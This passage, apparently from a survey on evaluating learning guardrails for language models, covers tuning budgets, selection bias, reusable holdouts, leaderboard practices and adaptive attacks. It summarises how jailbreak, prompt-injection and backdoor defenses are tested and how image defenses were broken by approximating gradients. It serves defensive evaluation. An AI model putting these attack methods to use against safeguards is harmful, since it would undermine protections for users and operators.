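The LSTM went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favored the LSTM, but thought it more likely that the RHN gained little because its developers had already tuned it heavily. They call such tuning nearly unavoidable when developing a new model.

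Their own comparison was slightly uneven, since they tried the LSTM at three depths and each rival at only one depth. With a single layer, the LSTM scored 59.5 on Penn Treebank, almost the same as the NAS cell, so its lead there depends on the extra depths. On WikiText-2, the single-layer LSTM scored 65.9, clearly better than both rivals.

Settings that suited one dataset could also be poor for another. A single-layer LSTM with settings from Penn Treebank scored 76.3 on WikiText-2, compared with 65.9 after tuning on WikiText-2. That difference is larger than the one between the best and worst designs in the last column. A guardrail using settings chosen for another company's traffic could be at a similar disadvantage.

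*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions of generative adversarial networks, image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. It tested them on four datasets, using the same architecture throughout and a random search over settings for each version. Most versions reached similar scores with enough trials and restarts, and the study found no evidence that any consistently beat one of the original versions. More computation and tuning could therefore explain improvements that earlier papers had credited to new algorithms. Repeating the study would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor.

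Neural architecture search automates the design of networks. A natural control is random search, which draws designs at random from the same range and keeps the best. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) combined random search with early stopping, which abandons unpromising designs before training finishes. The combination did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on two standard benchmarks. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight search methods with the average randomly drawn design on five datasets, and many of the methods struggled to beat it. Training tricks and the experts' choice of which designs to allow had a large effect on the published scores.

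Learning defenses could use the same kind of control. A simple program would propose random changes, such as small edits to the current rules, and send them through the same acceptance gate as the real system's candidates. If an LLM that studies each failure does no better than this program, the improvement comes from testing many candidates rather than from the LLM's analysis.

Newer work shows the same problem in the training of large language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined ten optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Earlier papers had claimed that various new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. When all ten were carefully tuned, the best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights and only 1.1 times as fast on models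 with 1.2 billion. Equal tuning reduced the advantage but did not eliminate it. None of these experiments involved safety defenses, so the effect sizes may not carry over. But guardrails have the same kinds of settings, and their developers have the same reasons to tune their own method most.

### Rules for equal effort and failed runs

Automated machine learning (AutoML) builds programs that choose and tune models without an expert, and researchers in the field have drawn up rules for comparing these programs. In *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, Lindauer and Hutter (2019) ask researchers to use the same range of designs and the same training code for every method, to include random search in the comparison, and to repeat runs with different random seeds. They also ask researchers to report the effort spent on the whole process, including any tuning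 of the search method itself. For a learning defense, that would include the effort of deciding how often to update and how strict to make the gate.

*AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2024) compares nine AutoML systems on 104 tasks with the same hardware and time limits. These limits equalize effort during the test but don't account for earlier work. Developers who chose their system's default settings using the same public datasets have in effect done some of the tuning in advance.

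When an AutoML run crashes or runs out of memory, *AMLB* gives it the score of a trivial predictor that returns the same answer for every input. Leaving failed runs out would be worse, because systems tend to fail on the largest or most awkward datasets, and a system could then raise its average by crashing on tasks it would have done badly. The trivial predictor's score is still arguably too harsh, since a real user would restart the program or switch to a simpler model.

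Learning defenses have a more natural fallback, because a failed update leaves the previous version in service. Suppose the old version lets 30% of attacks through. Of ten update runs, eight produce a version that lets 5% through, and two crash. Ignoring the crashes gives an average attack success rate of 5%, but counting them as runs that kept the old version gives 10%, which is what an operator could expect.

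Readers can check this only if researchers report it, and many have not. Dodge and colleagues examined 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. They found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range of settings searched.

### What counts toward a defense's budget

A tuning budget for a defense has at least six parts:

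- Trials: every setting, prompt wording and version that the developers test, including the ones they drop.
- Computation: the machine time for training and for running the tests.
- Labels: the examples that someone has marked as harmful or harmless.
- Generated data: synthetic attacks and harmless requests, including failed attempts to write them.
- Judge calls: each time a language model assesses a conversation or a candidate.
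- Human hours: reviewing examples, writing prompts, fixing crashes and deciding what to try next.

Equalizing one measure of tuning effort can leave the others far apart. Dodge and colleagues gave two text classifiers 50 trials each. A trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression, the simpler classifier, and 39 seconds for a convolutional neural network (CNN), which also ran on more powerful hardware. Training therefore took 78 seconds in total for logistic regression and more than half an hour for the CNN. Equalizing computation can also leave some of it uncounted. If a developer pays an outside company for judge calls, a count of the developer's own machine hours will miss them.

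Past human effort is especially hard to count. As Dodge and colleagues point out, experience with a popular model helps people choose a good range of settings, and no one records how many hours that experience took. This can favor the older method. A released guardrail such as Llama Guard already includes a lot of its developer's work, so a small research group has not necessarily put more total work into its new defense. Testers can at least equalize the effort after a common starting point and describe the earlier effort separately.

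If the winning method had a smaller tuning budget than its rival, giving it more effort would not overturn the result. But if it had the larger budget, it may have won because of the method, the budget or both.

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) are unusually careful about budgets. They train a language-model code reviewer against an attacking model. The attacker edits an application so that the edit passes the application's tests but may hide a security flaw, and the reviewer has to tell flawed edits from harmless ones. A program runs each edit in isolation and tries a real exploit. The reviewer stops learning before the final tests, so it is not a learning defense, but the comparison raises the same budget questions.

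One unit of budget covers one edit that the attacker writes and the program checks. A run of the full method uses 2,000 units. It trains four attackers and four reviewers, and compares each model's performance with that of a peer facing the same task. The table shows balanced accuracy on four applications that were not in the training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed edits caught and the share of harmless edits passed, so guessing would score 50%.

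| Version | Equal budget | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training on labeled examples only | No | 59.3% |
| One attacker and one reviewer | Yes | 61.4% |
| Four of each, judged against their own second attempts | Yes | 62.4% |
| Full method | Yes | 64.8% |

The method's 5.5-point lead over training on labeled examples measures the value of the whole extra training phase, because the version trained on labeled examples is the starting point for the others and uses none of the 2,000 units. Its leads of 3.4 and 2.4 points over the two equal-budget versions are better evidence about the method itself.

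Even the 2.4-point lead reflects a difference in task variety that the budget unit does not capture. Each model received the same number of updates and samples in both four-member versions, but it was given 500 different tasks under the full method and 250 tasks twice each in the version with second attempts. Pahwa and colleagues attribute the lead to this variety. The lead fell from 3.5 to 1.2 points as the budget grew, which fits their explanation but does not prove it. Covering more tasks on a fixed budget is a legitimate advantage, though a different method might achieve it more simply.

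Pahwa and colleagues also used their method to train a jailbreak guardrail. Attacks succeeded on 4.6% of test items, compared with 8.9% for WildGuard, a released guardrail of the same size that they mark as not budget-matched. They also trained a version with the same budget and four models on each side, but without the paper's main idea, the comparison between peers on the same task. Its attack success rate was 5.9%. That version accounts for 3 points of the 4.3-point lead over WildGuard, so 1.3 points is a better estimate of what peer comparison adds. In a separate test with 250 safe prompts, refusal rates for all three guardrails ranged from 3.8% to 4.2%, a difference of about one prompt, so extra refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

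### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

Two defenses with equal tuning budgets can still end up at different operating points, and an update can move a defense to a new operating point even if its threshold stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect of updates on probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold.

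The largest change came when they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B, an open language model, with the version trained to follow instructions.

| | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.01% | 39.6% |
| After the update, old threshold | 15.12% | 79.1% |
| After the update, threshold re-set | about 1% | 35.1% |

The update makes detection slightly worse at the original false-alarm rate, even though detection seems to have doubled at the old threshold. A table that reported only the share of harmful prompts caught at that threshold would make the update look like a great success.

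AUROC, a common summary measure, would not have shown the change either, since it only went from 0.917 to 0.911. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so it depends on the ranking of prompts and not on the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of them. If the update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 15%, but the ranking does not change. Shire and Kim found that shifts in the mean and spread of the scores explained most of the changes they measured.

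The shift can also go the other way. When one instruction-following version of Mistral-7B replaced another, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC. Across 18 tests on 16 updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. These experiments changed the model the probe reads, whereas a learning defense usually changes its own weights or rules. Retraining a classifier can shift its scores in the same way, so testers need to check the threshold after each update.

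Matching false-alarm rates on the gate set takes a lot of harmless requests. With 1,000 of them, a 1% rate means ten false alarms, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 5,000, the interval narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

Some defenses have no threshold to adjust. For example, a list of text patterns either blocks a request or lets it through. The tester can adjust the other defense instead. Slater's learned rules raised false alarms on at most 2.31% of harmless prompts, so for a fair test, the tester would set Llama Guard 4's threshold to produce the same rate and then compare the attacks each one misses.

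The harmless requests used to set the threshold also need protection from attackers. Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a reference set of 1,000 and reset the threshold as if the whole set were harmless. The new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

### Methods that need a larger budget

Developers can object that equal budgets penalize methods designed to use more data or computation. In RapidResponseBench, fine-tuning a guardrail did worse than adding a protective instruction when no synthetic attacks were available, but much better with 1,000 variants per strategy. Testing with a small budget would have ruled out fine-tuning, which an operator with more resources should choose.

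The best reply is to report performance across a range of tuning budgets. Dodge and colleagues plotted the expected best score of their two text classifiers against the number of trials. Logistic regression scored higher for budgets of fewer than ten trials, and the CNN scored higher for larger ones. With a plot like this, readers can look up the result for the number of trials they can run.

Pahwa and colleagues plotted accuracy against budget. Their full method needed about 1,000 units to match the accuracy that the version with second attempts reached with 2,000. The version without comparison on the same task stayed about 2.3 points behind, and a larger budget did not close that gap within the range tested.

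For learning defenses, the vertical axis should show attack success at a fixed false-alarm rate, with the same attacker budget at every point. The horizontal axis should include resources used both before and after release. One axis cannot show six kinds of resources, so testers can convert them to money or plot the largest ones separately. The curves apply only to the budgets tested, and a method that is still improving at the largest budget might overtake others at a higher one.

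The same plot should include a frozen defense whose whole tuning budget is used before release. If its attack success rate has leveled off with more tuning but is still well above the learning defense's, too little tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

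## The statistics of picking the best of many candidates

Even with equal tuning budgets, a developer who tests many candidates and keeps the best will tend to pick one whose test happened to go well. This selection bias makes the winner's score better, on average, than its real performance.

### How much luck the winner has

Suppose a developer builds $K$ candidates that all let through the same true share $p$ of attacks, and tests each one on $n$ attacks. Each measured rate differs from $p$ by a random error. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

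$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With enough test attacks, the errors follow a bell curve. The chance that a candidate looks better than it is by more than $z$ standard errors is then roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$, ignoring a factor that changes slowly. Among $K$ candidates, about one will be this lucky when $K e^{-z^2/2} = 1$. Solving for $z$ gives $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$, so the winner's attack success rate looks too low by roughly

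$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln K}.$$

If 20 candidates each have a true attack success rate of 10% and are each measured on 500 attacks, the standard error of each measurement is 1.34 percentage points. The formula gives 2.45 standard errors for the best candidate's error, which is too high because the factor it ignores still matters when $K$ is this small. The exact average for the most favorable of 20 normally distributed errors is 1.87 standard errors, or 2.5 points, so the best candidate appears to let through about 7.5% of attacks.

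| Candidates | Formula, in standard errors | Exact average, in standard errors | Apparent rate of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 9.2% |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.16 | 8.4% |
| 20 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 6.6% |

If a frozen defense also lets through 10% of attacks and is tested only once, it will score 10% on average. The winner of the 20 candidates will seem to stop a quarter of the attacks that get past the frozen defense, although the two are equally good. If two learning defenses each choose from 20 candidates, luck improves their scores by similar amounts, so much of the bias cancels.

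These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent, as they would be if each candidate were tested on its own 500 attacks. Developers usually test all candidates on the same attacks, so an easy set makes every candidate look good. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates affects which one wins. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the bias shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, it falls by half, and the best of the 20 appears to let through about 8.7%. Candidates that are small edits of one version will fail on mostly the same attacks, so their correlation may be high.

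The simplest remedy is to retest the winner on attacks that were not used to choose it. The new score still has random error, but no selection bias.

### How gate decisions leak information

The calculation above treats the candidates as fixed before testing starts. In a learning defense, each candidate builds on versions that passed the gate earlier, so information about the gate set gets into later versions even if no version trains on that set.

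Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (data set aside for checking results), each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout. This selection favored attributes that happened to match the holdout labels, and combining them added up those chance matches.

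A learning defense can do the same with filters. If each new filter passes the gate because it slightly raises the score on the gate set by chance, a version with 50 such filters may score well on that set but no better than before on new attacks.

The bias from combining candidates grows much faster with their number than the bias from choosing the best one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions in which a contestant submits $k$ random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. On a test set of $n$ items, the vote beats chance by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 therefore multiplies this bias by 10, while the same increase in the number of fixed candidates roughly doubles the bias from choosing the best one.

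Developers can limit the leak by looking only at whether each candidate passed. After 20 decisions there are still $2^{20}$ possible sequences of passes and failures, or about a million, and each could have led to a different next candidate. But if the developers agree beforehand to retire the gate set after three candidates pass, at most 1,351 sequences are possible. If any candidate fixed in advance would have a probability of at most $\beta$ of passing undeservedly, the next candidate's probability is at most $1{,}351\,\beta$. Dwork and colleagues use this counting argument for a procedure they call SparseValidate.

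The argument fails if developers see more than the decision. If an LLM sees which attacks in the gate set got through and writes rules against them, it is in effect training on that set.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues also designed a reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, that gives numerical answers. Developers can examine the training data freely but can query the holdout only through a program, which does the following for each candidate:

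1. Compute the candidate's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to it, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout average with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget $B$.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

When a candidate does about as well on the holdout as in training, the developer learns only that the two scores are close. The noise hides the influence of any single holdout example.

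Suppose developers ask about $m$ candidates and want every answer to be within $\tau$ of the true value, with probability at least $1-\beta$. The guarantee holds until $B$ candidates have overfitted the training data, provided that the number of holdout examples is at least on the order of

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}.$$

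The first factor is what $m$ candidates fixed in advance would need, and the second is the increase needed when each candidate can depend on earlier answers. The number of candidates matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm.

However, the constants in the proof are so large that it requires about 28 million holdout examples for 100 candidates, a budget of five, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these settings for direct use. In their experiment, a looser version with 10,000 holdout examples and a threshold of 4 points prevented the overfitting described above.

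A learning defense that stores past attacks may block nearly every attack in its update data, so its training score will differ from its holdout score almost every time, and each difference uses up budget. The proof also holds for other initial estimates, so developers could replace the training score with the score on a second sample of attacks that the defense has not learned from.

The Ladder is simpler, because it tracks only the best result so far. Blum and Hardt designed it for competition leaderboards, but it works much like an acceptance gate:

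1. Measure the new candidate's error rate on the holdout.
2. If it beats the best reported rate by more than a fixed step, report the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, report the old best rate again.

Suppose the current version lets through 30% of attacks and the step is 2 points. A candidate that lets through 29% gets the reply "30%", so its developer can't tell whether it was slightly better or much worse. One that lets through 27.4% gets the reply "28%" and becomes the new best. The reported rate can fall at most 15 times from 30%, however many candidates the developer submits.

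With $k$ submissions, $n$ holdout examples and a suitable step, the reported best rate stays within the order of $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true best, with high probability. Blum and Hardt also prove that no scoring method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, even for candidates fixed in advance. This lower bound grows with the number of candidates at the same rate as the formula for selection bias.

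The step is hard to choose in practice, so one version of the method sets it automatically. It compares the new candidate with the best one item by item and requires an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference. Under the random-list attack, with 4,000 holdout labels, this version had only a small bias, while the scoring rule used by the competition site Kaggle became badly misleading.

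The Ladder's guarantee applies to one sequence of submissions. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the holdout must grow in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant uses. Engineers or AI agents improving the same defense should therefore share one Ladder instead of each starting their own.

### When the attacks change

Both guarantees assume that the holdout examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and they cover performance only on that distribution. If the gate set contains attacks from March, a reusable holdout can help show that a candidate stops 90% of attacks like those. If attackers switch to a new technique in April and the true attack success rate rises to 30%, the guarantee still holds for the March attacks but doesn't cover the new ones.

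Developers therefore need to replace gate data regularly, which also removes the information that earlier decisions leaked. They must then measure the current version again on the new data. Otherwise, a candidate might fail only because the new attacks are harder than the old ones, or pass because they are easier. Each replacement requires new labels, which count toward the tuning budget.

### Evidence that reuse can be harmless

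Image researchers spent years tuning classifiers on the same few public test sets, so selection bias should have been severe. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of two of these test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They drew images from the original sources and followed the original labeling procedures as closely as they could.

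Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Such a drop could come from models that fit the old test images too closely, harder images in the new set, or chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for only about one point.

Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models to separate the other two causes. If researchers had overfitted the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, since they came after the most tuning, but they lost less. On CIFAR-10, a standard network fell from 93.5% to 85.2%, and the best model only from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

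This is good evidence that reuse did not cause most of the drop. Small differences in how people selected the images explain it better, since Recht and colleagues almost exactly recovered the original ImageNet accuracies using only the easiest of their new images. An earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), also found no overfitting from tuning on test error, but left open whether other tasks, such as language modeling, would show the same.

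One reason for the good result may be that image classifiers make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found, in theory and in experiments, that this similarity lets a test set be reused more before models overfit to it. Another possible reason is that researchers often ask only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, which, as Blum and Hardt point out, amounts to running the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in a Kaggle competition with 1,785 scored submissions.

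Some of this should carry over to learning defenses, because successive versions of a guardrail are often similar and a gate that demands a clear improvement limits how much information leaks from the gate set. But the differences are large enough that developers shouldn't count on it. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the old test, so noise of a point or less could rarely change their order. A guardrail update may lower attack success by only 2 points on a gate set of 500 attacks, where the standard error is over 1 point. An automated update loop can also try thousands of candidates and optimize the gate score directly, which is closer to the random-list attack than to a decade of published research.

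The drop in accuracy may matter more than the stable ranking. Accuracy on ImageNet fell 11 points even though researchers tried to copy the test set exactly, and attackers deliberately look for inputs that differ from past ones.

### Private testing and selective disclosure

Readers can allow for selection bias only if they know how many candidates there were. On public leaderboards, they often don't.

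The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by having visitors choose between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in one month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points on the site's rating scale.

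Testing more versions can also produce a better model, so part of a higher score may reflect real improvement. But picking the best score also favors lucky results, an advantage that a competitor with a single entry doesn't get. In the earlier example, where each guardrail truly lets through 10% of attacks and each test uses 500 attacks, the best of 27 equally good guardrails would appear to let through about 7.3%. A reader who sees only that figure can't correct it.

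Some companies also received far more data from visitors than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available weights received 29.7% between them. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Failed entries were also hard to trace, because the site had quietly stopped showing 205 models but listed only 47 as retired.

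Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. They also submitted private versions to measure the advantage. In December 2024, the site's operators responded to the researchers' early questions with a public policy that promised to sample models consistently, but the researchers still saw differences afterward. They recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each provider to a few private versions at a time, such as three.

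A guardrail developer can do the same thing without a leaderboard, by testing many versions on a public benchmark and reporting one.

### A record of rejected candidates

Developers can solve this problem by publishing a record of every candidate they built. Each entry allows a different check.

| What the record contains | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates built, including crashed ones | How much luck to expect in the winning score |
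| Each candidate's gate scores, with the size of the gate set | How much of the difference between candidates is real |
| Reason for each rejection | Whether the developer applied the same rule throughout, and which candidate another rule would have chosen |
| Cost of each candidate | The full tuning budget, and the cost of each accepted update |
| Rollbacks, with dates and reasons | How often the gate accepted a version that failed in service |

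The gate scores are especially useful because their spread helps show how much the candidates truly differ. Suppose the standard error is 1.34 points and the scores of 20 candidates have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Chance would produce about 92% of that variance, so the candidates are practically indistinguishable. If the standard deviation were 3 points, chance would produce only about 20% of the variance. A candidate that scored 5 points above the average would then have a true lead of about 4 points, assuming that errors are independent and that both errors and true quality follow a bell curve.

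Rollbacks are harder to interpret because they only include failures the developer found. If a developer accepted ten versions and withdrew two, the gate was wrong about at least 20% of the versions it accepted. A developer who never withdraws a version may have an excellent gate or may not be looking for failures.

In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) publishes part of such a record for a prompt-injection defense. A language model removes commands from untrusted text before answering, and an automated search tunes the prompts for this before release. The search started once from deliberately poor prompts and once from better ones, and accepted 3 of 12 candidates each time. It then measured the surviving candidates again on a larger sample before choosing the final version, which reduces the advantage of a candidate that was merely lucky in the first round.

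The final version resisted 98.3% of attacks on the data used for selection and 94% on new data that Shkolnikov used only once, but the two figures use different scoring methods. The first comes from a simple check for a forbidden word, and the second comes from a language model that judged whether the defense had really obeyed the attacker. The simple check gives 85% on the new data, so the drop is over 13 points with similar scoring. Selection bias may explain part of this drop, but the new data also included attack templates from another benchmark. The paper gives the number of rejected candidates but not their scores, so readers can't tell how much the candidates differed.

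### Registering predictions in advance

Even with a complete record of candidates, developers can still change the analysis after seeing the results, such as by dropping an inconvenient run or redefining success. To prevent this, researchers can write down their predictions and rules before an experiment, a practice called preregistration.

For *TARE* (2026), a study of backdoor defenses, Xu, Xu and Zhu published 25 preregistrations and a scorecard that gives the probability they assigned to each prediction and whether it came true. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. To measure how much each defense lowers accuracy, they also ran it on a model without a working backdoor.

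A standard benchmark sets the strength of ANP, a defense that removes suspicious parts of a network, by choosing whichever setting gives the lowest attack success on the test set. A real defender can't do this. Xu and colleagues gave a 60% probability that a rule using only accuracy would lead to a similar accuracy loss, within one percentage point. This prediction failed on models without a backdoor, where the loss was 2.49 points under the benchmark's rule and 6.44 under theirs. With no backdoor to remove, differences in attack success were just noise, so the benchmark's rule often picked a setting that removed very little and understated the loss.

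Xu and colleagues also counted a prediction as failed when they could not test it properly. Four predictions covered models with 5% and 1% tampered training data, but most of the backdoors didn't work at 1%, so the team counted all four as failures. Alongside the scorecard, they list six decisions made after data had come in. One was to exclude a run in which a defense had ruined the model. They report an average drop in performance of 2.41 points without that run and 10.67 with it, so readers can choose which figure to use.

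The main weakness is that the researchers kept the preregistrations themselves, so readers have to trust the dates. Developers of learning defenses could use an outside registry instead. Before building the first candidate, they could register the gate's rule, the maximum number of candidates, when they will retire the gate set, and the result they expect on the final test set.

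## Attack experiments on defenses that do not learn between attacks

Preregistration and an untouched test set guard against a developer's luck and hindsight, but the attacks in the test stay fixed. A real attacker can study a defense and design an attack for it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. They developed most of the methods for testing against such attacks using defenses that do not change between attacks, starting with image classifiers.

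### How adaptive attacks became standard

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In a typical test on images, the attacker may change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual attack repeats one step many times:

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the current image, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to change each color value to make $L$ larger, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If a value has moved past the limit, Proj moves it back to the limit.

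A defense can defeat a gradient-based attack by spoiling the gradient, such as with a rounding step or random noise, even though images that fool the classifier still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defenses at a leading 2018 conference relied on this effect. They broke six completely and one partly by approximating the missing gradients or averaging over the noise. They point out that a developer must show that no attack works, because a single working attack disproves a defense.

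Developers responded by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defenses they examined, using only known techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without changing it to suit the new one, so attacks described as adaptive could still be weak. The 13 defenses illustrate different ideas and are not a random sample, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field.

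One method, adversarial training, has held up better. It generates new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the field and still counts the method as robust in tests, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

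### Checks that matter for a comparison

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned the early failures into a checklist. Several items apply directly to comparing defenses:

- Threat model: state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works.
- Whole system: attack the complete defense, including any step that processes the input first.
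- Ordinary inputs: report accuracy when there is no attack. If the defense rejects suspicious inputs, show the trade-off at every threshold.
- Convergence: check that doubling the number of attack steps does not raise the success rate. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
- Attack budget: plot success against the size of the change the attacker may make, up to the point where every attack succeeds.
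- Transfer: develop attacks on a similar undefended model and try them on the defended one.
- Removal of parts: take out components of the defense and attack what remains.
- Rivals: compare a new defense only with earlier ones that nobody has broken.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting an input as robust only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. Suppose one attack breaks 30 of 100 inputs and another breaks 20 different ones. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs the classifier still gets right under attack, would be 70% against the stronger attack alone but 50% against an attacker who can try both. This difference matters when the strength of each attack varies between defenses. Researchers dispute how far to take worst-case scoring, as discussed in the next section.

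The checklist comes with a warning that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defense could pass every check, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, does not pass them all.

### Nine defenses that adapt to each image

Per-input adaptive defenses, which run a fresh optimization for each image, are the image defenses most like learning defenses. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Some adjust the image before classifying it, and others adjust the classifier. The natural control for each defense is its underlying static model, which is the same classifier without the optimization.

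The table shows four of the nine defenses on the CIFAR-10 test images. The percentages are robust accuracy, so higher is better. Running time is relative to the static model.

| Defense | What it does with each image | Claimed | Measured | Static model alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Solves an equation designed to settle on a stable answer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
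| Anti-Adversaries | Changes the image to make the classifier surer of its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Natural supervision | Changes the image until altered copies of it look alike to a second network | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adaptive Denoising Purification | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Five of the nine defenses were built on a static model that was already robust, and none of the five improved on it. With the optimization added, four scored 1.0 to 5.5 points lower than that model alone, and Anti-Adversaries scored the same. The smallest gaps are 10 or 20 images per thousand, which is weak evidence that the optimization did harm but much better evidence that it did not help, because a stronger attack could only lower the defended score further.

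The other four defenses started from static models with robust accuracies between 0% and 7.7%. All four improved on those models, but even the best, Adaptive Denoising Purification, reached only about half the robust accuracy of the static model that Anti-Adversaries was built on. All nine defenses also increased running time, by a factor of 2 to 518, with a median of 46. An operator willing to accept that slowdown could run a larger static model instead, so a fair comparison would give the static model the same amount of computation.

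SODEF's claimed robust accuracy was too high partly because of how AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, handles failure. SODEF's developers ran AutoAttack on the static model and tested the full defense on the resulting images. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original, and it fails often on a robust model. Most of the "attacks" were therefore unaltered images, which the defense classified correctly. When Croce and colleagues also passed on the altered images from failed attempts, SODEF's robust accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%. The developers of natural supervision built their attacks against the static model alone. Croce and colleagues got almost the claimed figure, 63.9%, with such attacks, but attacking the full defense directly lowered it to 58.4%.

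Anti-Adversaries shows why the static control is useful. The defense makes a classifier more confident in the answer it has already chosen. This does not change the answer, so the defense cannot add any real robustness and only disrupts attacks that rely on the classifier's confidence scores. An attack that used only the final label succeeded equally often with and without the defense.

For future tests, Croce and colleagues recommend these steps:

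1. Transfer attacks from the underlying static model, including altered inputs that did not quite fool it.
2. Use attacks that see only the model's outputs to check whether the defense is more robust than the static model.
3. Attack the full defense using its gradients, and approximate them where the defense blocks them.
4. If the defense is random, average over the randomness or fix it.
5. Design an attack for the specific defense, and check that it does better than the general ones.

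For a learning defense, the closest equivalent to the static model is the same system with updates switched off, as in the frozen-memory arm of the Self-Evolving Defense experiment. A tester can take every attack that beats the frozen version and try it on the learning version. If those attacks work equally well on both, learning has not helped against them. The tester must still attack the learning version directly and repeat the attacks after an update.

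### Twelve language-model defenses

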